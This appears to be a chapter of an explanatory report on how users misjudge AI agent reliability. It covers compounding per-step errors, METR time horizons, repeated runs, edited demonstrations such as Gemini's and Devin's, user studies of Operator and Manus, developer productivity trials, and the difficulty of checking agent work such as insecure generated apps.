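Rarer failures also leave users with fewer examples to learn from. A user whose agent is right 70% of the time will almost certainly see a failure within 20 tasks, but if the agent is right 98% of the time, the user has a two-in-three chance of seeing none. Some failures follow no pattern in the tasks. In *Beyond accuracy*, a test of language models as tools for medical assessment, several models were flawless on one run and failed completely on another.

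Improvement can also lead users to delegate work they used to keep. Suppose the inbox owner has ten equally common kinds of job, and an agent is right 90% of the time on nine of them and 50% on the tenth. Its overall record is 86%, below the 92% break-even point, so an owner who goes by that record delegates nothing and loses nothing. Now suppose a better agent is right 99% of the time on the nine and 60% on the tenth. Its overall record is 95%, so the owner hands over everything, for an average gain of about $13 a job. The owner is better off than before, but each job of the tenth kind loses $141 on average. Keeping those jobs back would raise the average gain across all ten kinds to about $28 a job, roughly twice as much.

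To find it, the owner would have to keep a separate record for each kind of job, and a short record proves little. An agent that is right 85% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting ten jobs in a row right. The owner would need to check 36 jobs of the same kind, and find every one correct, before an agent only at the break-even point would have less than a 5% chance of producing the same record.

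## Why a reliable step does not make a reliable task

An agent's perfect record on one kind of job can lead users to overestimate its reliability on a longer one. Clearing an inbox might take an agent 20 steps, such as logging in, searching, reading a message and moving it to the trash. A user who watches some of those steps gets a sense of the agent's per-step reliability, the probability that it gets one step right. But the result depends on end-to-end reliability, the probability that the whole job comes out right, which can be far lower.

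### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the probabilities multiply. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* right with probability *pⁿ*.

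Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps. Since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, it fails the task nearly two times in three. To finish 90% of 20-step tasks, an agent needs a per-step reliability of 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995, which allows roughly one error in 190 steps.

| Per-step reliability | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
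|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in 50 steps, so a user who watches them could easily mistake it for one that does so 99.9% of the time. On a 100-step task, the 99% agent succeeds 37% of the time and the 99.9% agent 90%.

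The inbox owner from the earlier example needed the whole job to succeed 92% of the time. If the owner sees the agent get 95% of steps right and mistakes that for its success rate on the whole job, they expect to gain $13 per attempt. But if the job has 20 steps and any wrong step loses an important message, they lose about $247 per attempt on average.

### An agent's half-life

Steps are awkward to count, because one action can be a single click or a long program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, so its success rate falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

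*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is *pⁿ* again, with each minute of human work as a step. An agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 98.9% chance of getting through each minute.

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

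METR calls this half-life the agent's 50% time horizon. Under the model, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. That is 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success, about a seventh for 90%, and about a seventieth for 99%. By this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about four minutes.

METR's measurements show an even larger drop. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 software and research tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve relating success to human time. The agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with about three times in Ord's half-life model. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus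 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. From the same 50% horizon, the model would predict 93 minutes at 80% success, and a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task.

Ord claims only that a constant failure rate is roughly right for these tasks. He judged that his curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Neither curve is a safe guide to very high reliability, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%.

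### Where the model goes wrong

Part of the discrepancy may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a problem Ord himself raises. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and ten hours on the rest, and each kind follows the model exactly. The combined tasks then have a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 36 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes, roughly a quarter as long. This happens because the hard tasks cause failures even when they are short, while the easy ones still often succeed when they are long. A greater contrast in difficulty would widen the gap.

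The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how many steps an agent needs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. For document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, an agent could need four to eight actions, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the agents' average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document work.

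Even within software, task difficulty does not rise steadily with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. METR estimates its 80% horizons from a curve that assumes a steady rise, so a figure such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes could easily be wrong. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a small change in an agent's success rate causes a large change in its horizon.

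In real work, agents also succeed less often on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This drop is smaller than the half-life model predicts, since doubling the length should have cut 46% to 21%. The kind of work mattered more than this difference in length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

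The half-life model therefore tends to underestimate agents' success rates on long tasks and overestimate them on short ones. The overestimate is more dangerous for someone deciding what to delegate. A user who knows only that an agent completes five-hour tasks half the time is likely to overestimate how reliable it is on a half-hour task.

### Horizons beyond the test

METR's estimates have become less certain as agents have improved. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. The 2025 test contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) raised the number to 31 in January 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, still had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates have also become more sensitive to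 choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

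Progress on tests may also outpace progress at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam is a critic of those extrapolations, and the data come only from OpenAI, but they give users a reason not to assume they can safely hand over a day's work to an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

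### The same task, run again

Users often delegate the same task repeatedly. An agent that tidies an inbox every night and succeeds 98% of the time has only about a 55% chance of getting through a month without a failure, assuming one night's result does not affect the next. Researchers distinguish pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. They also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. As *k* increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

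The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a test of short desktop jobs. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on only about 36%. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a user who watched one attempt could have seen either result.

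When each task was run three times, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 58% of runs (pass@1) and solved 45% of tasks all three times (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, pass^3 would have been 0.58³, or about 19%. It was much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. One success is therefore evidence that the agent will succeed at the same task again. After one success, the chance that the next two attempts would both succeed was 79% for the GPT-5 agent and 87% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Still, a user who stopped checking the GPT-5 agent after one good run would see a failure in the next two runs about one time in five.

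Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words made two small models more consistent but a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen cut Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. Clearer instructions helped more, raising pass^3 to 67% for Claude and from 45% to 58% for GPT-5. So some of the inconsistency came from requests that the agents could reasonably interpret in several ways, such as "clear out the old mail".

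Newer agents pass more of the OSWorld tasks than these models do, but a higher pass@1 on short tasks does not guarantee consistency on long ones. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass@1 on tasks of up to five minutes, at 95%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 94%. On tasks of two hours or more, GLM fell to 67% and MiniMax to 83%. Someone who tried both on short tasks could not have told which would do better on long ones.

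### How people judge a chain of events

Users could multiply the probabilities themselves, but people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all occur, as Cohen, Chesnick and Haran found in 1972. Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) offered participants a choice between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance.

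In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. The 90% chance of one red marble is easy to see, and people don't reduce it enough for the other six draws. Tversky and Kahneman expected the same bias to make people too optimistic about plans that need a series of things to go right. They also described how people underestimate the chance that at least one part of a complicated system will fail.

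An agent's user could make the same mistake by assuming that the whole task is as reliable as each step. This is an inference, since the participants in these experiments judged gambles, not software. Bar-Hillel's result also concerns a choice between two nearly equal chances, so it shows the direction of the error but not whether someone would judge a 36% chance to be 50% or 90%.

The bias may be worse with agents. The people choosing between bags of marbles knew the odds and the number of draws, whereas a user often knows neither the agent's per-step reliability nor how many steps a task will take. But someone who has delegated the same job many times can count how often the whole job came out right instead of estimating it from the steps. If this reasoning holds, the bias should do the most harm when a user moves from short jobs to a first long one, or when failures are too hard to notice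 for the count to be accurate.

### When agents repair their mistakes

The formula *pⁿ* assumes that steps are independent and that any wrong step spoils the task. Neither is always true. Errors tend to cluster, and if the average step stays equally reliable, clustering raises the share of tasks completed above *pⁿ*. Alenezi concludes the opposite, that clustering makes *pⁿ* an upper limit. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step reliability is 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because the errors fall on fewer tasks.

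Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than *pⁿ* in their tests because an agent that makes an error tends to persist in it. They demonstrate the faster fall with two of their ten models, treating tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones. The same calculation for all ten models predicts an average success rate of about 46% on those tasks. The observed average was 50.5%, so their data do not show a general decline faster than *pⁿ*.

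Repair makes a bigger difference. If an agent notices and fixes a share *c* of its wrong steps before they do any damage, its chance of finishing correctly becomes [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ. With a per-step reliability of 95%, the results are:

| Share of wrong steps repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 8% |
| Eight in ten | 82% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |

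An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its errors is as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. An agent can therefore complete long tasks even though it often makes mistakes.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. People may still recover better than agents. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time when the task was 1.5 hours long. If they had failed at a constant rate over time, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that they may have been correcting earlier mistakes,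 but notes that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times after a failure, without explaining what was wrong. The GPT-5 agent's success rate rose from 58% to 65%. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, six attempts would have raised the rate above 99%, so most of the failures had causes that retrying did not remove. When a simulated user explained the problem, the rate reached 73%. Clearer instructions raised the rate to 68% in a single attempt, higher than with unexplained retries.

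In both retry experiments, the test's scoring system determined that the agent had failed. An agent working on someone's inbox has no such system. It can react to an error message or a failed search, but filing an email in the wrong folder produces neither. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback.

Such silent errors limit how much an agent can repair. If one in five wrong steps leaves no sign, an agent that fixes every error it notices can repair only four in five. At 95% per-step reliability, it will still fail 18% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. Repair makes the agent far more reliable, but all of its remaining failures look like finished work to the user. If each unnoticed error costs $400, the inbox owner would still lose about $45 per 20-step attempt. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour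 research tasks* describes the same difficulty inside OpenAI, where apparently completed work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

An agent also has to notice a mistake while it can still be fixed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR acknowledges very few of its tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom ruins them. In such a test, an agent that deletes the wrong file can often restore it and still pass. But if an agent sends a confidential email and only then notices that the address was wrong, it cannot undo the mistake.

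## Demonstrations, launch claims and inflated expectations

Before people use an agent, most of what they know about it comes from the company that sells it, through a video, a launch post or a benchmark score. A video of an agent clearing an inbox without a mistake can be genuine, but viewers can't tell from it how often the agent succeeds unless they know how many attempts the company made.

### What one successful take proves

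Suppose a company films *k* attempts at a task and publishes the best one. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The company therefore has a success to show with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This is pass@k again, but now the company decides which attempt the public sees.

| Agent's success rate | 1 take | 3 takes | 10 takes |
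|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a company films ten takes and publishes the best one, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will produce a good video 89% of the time, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost always produce one. A good video is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the better agent as with the worse one (the likelihood ratio). For success on a single unselected attempt, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A viewer who initially thought either agent equally likely should be 82% confident that it was the better one after seeing an unselected success, but only 53% confident after seeing the best of ten takes.

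Viewers seldom know *k*. If they think one take and ten takes equally likely, the ratio is about 1.7, still far below 4.5.

The same video is much stronger evidence that the agent can do the task at all. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding in any of ten takes, while one that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to, so the video favors the second agent by about 100 to 1. But an inbox owner deciding whether to delegate needs to know how often the agent succeeds, and the video provides almost no evidence about that.

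Companies can also choose the task, and because agents' abilities are uneven, success on a well-chosen task may not predict success on similar ones. Editing can remove long waits and wrong turns. Logging in to accounts and tidying files beforehand spares the agent problems it would meet in ordinary use. Summer Yue's test inbox, much smaller than her real one, had a similar effect by accident. Hidden human help can matter most. If staff quietly repair half of an agent's failures, a 20% success rate looks like 60%.

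### Gemini and Devin

In December 2023, Google released a video in which a person seems to hold a live spoken conversation with its new Gemini model about objects on a table. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it and mentions that it squeaks, but the model had learned about the squeak from a typed prompt. Gemini also appears to invent a geography game, but Google's staff had written the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong answer.

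Google disclosed some of this at the time. The video's description said the company had sped up the responses, and an accompanying blog post explained the method. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine. The Decoder (2023), which had described the demonstration as staged, later accepted that Gemini had the underlying capabilities. Both descriptions can be true, because the model did answer the prompts but viewers couldn't see how much of the reasoning the prompts supplied. Someone who relied on the video would expect Gemini to notice details and set its own rules, which is the kind of discretion a user hands over when delegating.

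In March 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own web browser, code editor and command line, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Cognition gave examples of Devin fixing bugs and training AI models, and said it could do real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The programmer Carl Brown disputed Cognition's Upwork video, arguing that the customer had asked for setup instructions, not code, and that some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had probably created itself.

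Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) states that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. That was far better than earlier systems, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. At that rate, a company that tried ten issues would have about a 78% chance of at least one success that it could film for a demonstration.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at the AI company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks from the team's own work. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Devin finished the first task, copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, in about an hour, with only a few minutes of the user's attention. Later tasks that looked similar failed. When asked to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than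 a day trying and made up features that didn't exist. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

The team could find no pattern that predicted success, but there may be one in its list of tasks. None of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, compared with three of the 11 that involved new projects or research. This is only a hint, because all three successes would fall in the second group by chance about 14% of the time. The test also covers one team's use of one product, and the team judged the results itself. Still, a video of only the three successes would have been persuasive, and Cognition's benchmark score would have prepared a buyer for the other 17 tasks much better than its demonstrations did.

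### Enforcement over exaggerated claims

Regulators have acted against some claims about what AI can do. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay of falsely promoting its service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such comparisons without evidence.

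In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases, but prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and that the actual automation rate was effectively zero.

Both cases were based on statements that the authorities considered false. A company that publishes its best take out of ten may not have made a false statement, so this exaggeration is probably harder to police. Buyers have to find out for themselves how well a product works, which can be hard, as it was with the 2025 agents Operator and Manus.

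### What newcomers made of Operator and Manus

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, examined how companies marketed 102 products as AI agents to the general public. They sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping groups: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (producing things such as slides or websites) and insight (finding and analyzing information). Companies advertised information retrieval for 98 of the products, but automation for only 36 and direct control of software for 18. The sample included the recommendation features of Netflix and Spotify. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "agent" about whether a product will act on an account or only make suggestions.

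The researchers then watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two agents that could control a computer. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each participant did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Participants generally completed the tasks, though the researchers had chosen simple ones they knew the agents could do. Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message. Many users did not realize anything had failed, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

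Participants also misunderstood how the work was divided. When Operator prompted them to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one complained. Some entered only the first step of a task, intending to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.

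Not all the mistakes came from expecting too much. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research. Another did not want to give the agent a Google password. Participants' ratings were high, averaging between 70 and 91 out of 100 for each combination of task and agent, and they were forgiving even when tasks failed. The novelty of the products may partly explain this.

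Shome and colleagues describe the difficulties as a gap between what companies promise and what new users can achieve. They show this gap convincingly for these two products in 2025, but they don't show that advertising caused the misunderstandings, because they didn't record which advertisements participants had seen or vary what they were told. Operator also froze without explanation, which would confuse even someone who had never seen a launch video.

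### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experience may not correct inflated expectations. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized trial by METR, the organization behind the time-horizon estimates. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and models from Anthropic.

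Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Months of direct experience had barely changed their estimate. This may be because a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and vice versa. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers were free not to use it, so on average they chose a slower way of working without realizing it. If time were all that mattered, that would be close to over-delegation. But the trial didn't measure whether the AI spared them effort they disliked, and it can't show whether demonstrations, colleagues or their own earlier successes had made them optimistic.

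The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, the estimated reduction in time was 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new ones, it was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so there may have been no effect in either group.

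METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took.

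METR therefore thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. In a progress report from the same month, METR says more firmly that the data suggest "material acceleration". The cautious version fits the numbers better. Either way, a developer who stopped using AI because of the 2025 result could now be under-delegating. The follow-up includes no new comparison of developers' beliefs with measured times, so it does not show whether they have become better at judging their own speed.

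### From high hopes to less supervision

Demonstrations can cause over-delegation only if they raise users' expectations and those expectations change what users do. The closest experimental evidence for both steps comes from driving. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) gave 90 drivers a short introduction to the same driver-assistance system. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and received materials that stressed its capabilities and convenience, while the rest were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained a false statement or left out important safety information.

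Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway. Those introduced to AutonoDrive kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for more of the drive. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system disengaged unexpectedly. More of them wrongly believed the system could avoid vehicles to the side, although all the materials stated it could not. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

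So an accurate but one-sided presentation can reduce supervision, at least in a car. A driver who lets go of the wheel resembles a user who stops reading an agent's actions, but the user is rarely in immediate physical danger, which may make them more or less careful. The experiment also changed the system's name and the emphasis of the materials at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

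Experiments with language models give weaker support for the second step. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read a page about one of six models and then work with that model on three creative tasks. The page described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed after people worked with the model, but it did not disappear. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to the measured quality of their work.

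That quality did not depend on the description either. In a task that involved inventing humorous acronyms, people given inflated descriptions submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording, which was the only sign of greater reliance. Some of that difference may come from the models, because the best model could not be described as better than it was, so people given inflated descriptions had weaker models on average. This also makes the lasting gap in impressions more striking, since people who thought more highly of their model had generally used a worse one.

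A message can also make people more careful. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led viewers to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second experiment with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The task was factual question answering, and participants could notice the inconsistencies, whereas an agent's silent errors give users no such clue.

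Other experiments found little or no effect on behavior. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), describing a system as adaptive AI raised people's expectations but did not significantly change their error rates. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants expected a sham AI system to help them whether the researchers had described it positively or negatively, and they still thought it effective after using it. If people already assume that AI will help, a single modest launch post or inflated video may do little to change their expectations.

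The evidence that presentation shapes beliefs is fairly good, and the driving study makes it plausible that those beliefs also reduce supervision of agents. But none of these experiments showed people a demonstration of an agent and then measured which tasks they delegated, how much access they granted or how often they checked on it.

### When a demonstration corrects a low expectation

People also underestimate AI, and when they do, a demonstration can improve their judgment. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best score to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached about 50%.

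People who are sure that an agent cannot plan a trip or build a working website will never ask it to, so they won't find out for themselves whether it can. A demonstration video can change their minds, even if the company chose it from ten takes, because one success is strong evidence that the agent can do the task. Viewers go wrong when they conclude from the video that the agent usually succeeds, and let it manage their inbox on that basis.

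A company could make its demonstrations more informative by stating how many attempts it made, how it chose the tasks, how long the agent took and when a person stepped in. Users can also run their own trials, where they know the number of attempts. Two successes in two trials favor the 90% agent over the 20% agent by about 20 to 1, much more than a best-of-ten video does.

Even then, the choice of tasks affects the result. Answer.AI's first two tasks both succeeded, and the team became excited about Devin. If the 20 tasks had come in random order, the chance of starting with two successes would have been under 2%. The team may have been very lucky, or it may have started with tasks that suited Devin unusually well. Users can reduce the risk of testing an agent on unusually suitable tasks by picking trial tasks at random from their ordinary work.

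## Delegating work the user cannot check

Trials on ordinary tasks are useful only if the user can tell which results are right. An inbox owner can see whether a receipt is in the right folder, but someone who asks an agent to prepare a tax return may not know a good one from a bad one. The time and skill a user needs to find out whether the work is right is its verification cost. Tasks fall into four rough classes:

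| Verification cost | Example | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A column total | Add it up again |
| High | A long report with 40 sources | Read the sources, perhaps a day's work |
| Beyond the user's skill | The security of a booking app | Pay someone who can judge it |
| Unknown until later | An unusual tax deduction | Wait to see whether the tax authority challenges it |

One job can fall into several classes. A shop owner can easily see whether an app takes bookings, but not whether a stranger could use it to download the customer list. The class also depends on the user as well as the task, since a security engineer could check for that flaw.

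### Where delegation saves most

People often save the most time or money by delegating work they can't do themselves, because they would otherwise have to learn a new skill or hire someone. But checking the work usually requires the same skill they lack.

Suppose a shop owner wants a booking app that would be worth $5,000. A developer would charge $4,000 for a sound one, leaving the owner $1,000 ahead, while an agent would build one for almost nothing. If the agent's app has a serious security flaw, the owner won't notice it. The app will then earn nothing, and leaked customer data will cost $20,000.

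A programmer who wants the same app could write it in time worth $1,500. They could also check the agent's version for $300, which would catch nine in ten flawed apps, and repair each one caught for $1,000. The table shows how much each user would gain on average by using the agent instead of the next best option.

| Chance that the agent's app is sound | Shop owner | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +$2,750 | +$1,030 |
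| 90% | +$1,500 | +$860 |
| 80% | −$1,000 | +$520 |
| 60% | −$6,000 | −$160 |

The owner gains more than the programmer when the agent is reliable but loses far more when it isn't. Under the break-even rule used for the inbox, delegating leaves the owner worse off on average when the chance of a flaw exceeds 16%. The owner can't tell whether that chance is 10% or 20%, because a flawed app looks the same to them as a sound one.

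### What people miss outside their field

In one small test, warnings and the chance of a cash bonus did not make up for missing skill. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a fictional company's sales data. None had worked in programming or data science. They read a plain-language account of what the AI's code did and found, with a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes. The three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

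All ten participants missed flaws in the AI's work that could have led to bad decisions, and they caught no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. When the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and just half the participants noticed. Most also didn't notice that its explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, although seasonal demand is a basic marketing concept.

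In a second survey of 18 people, setting out the AI's method in separate steps helped eight out of nine notice the single price. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four out of nine noticed it, although the alternatives seemed to help on other tasks. The groups were tiny, and the AI was Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. But the researchers had made sure that the code ran and that the explanations described it accurately, which an ordinary user could not count on.

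A newer agent made a subtler mistake. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a stand-in for departures. By default, the agent built this stand-in from the same variables it then used as predictors. The model's accuracy was above 90%, but this was meaningless because the model had only recovered the agent's own formula.

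Fifteen participants submitted work that included a trained model. Eleven of those models had an error called label leakage, and none of the participants who submitted them noticed it, including four with relevant expertise. Participants who understood their own work better submitted work that was 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for those who understood less. One designer sent the agent only two prompts and met every requirement for completeness, but could not explain how the model worked. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

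The researchers chose the task because it reliably produced this error, so 11 in 15 is not a general failure rate. The company also gave real job applicants several days for the same exercise. Some participants might have caught the problem with more time, but neither the work's polished appearance nor its accuracy score gave them a reason to check for errors.

Agents also leave security flaws in apps that otherwise work. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined a random sample of 200 publicly available web apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per app. About two-thirds were of high or critical severity, and 91% of the apps had at least one vulnerability. Better instructions and security-focused agent software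 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The study doesn't establish how many of the builders could program, and it didn't compare their apps with hand-written ones. Also, not every vulnerability exposes private data. An earlier study described in The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* found that 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, about 10%, let anyone see personal information.

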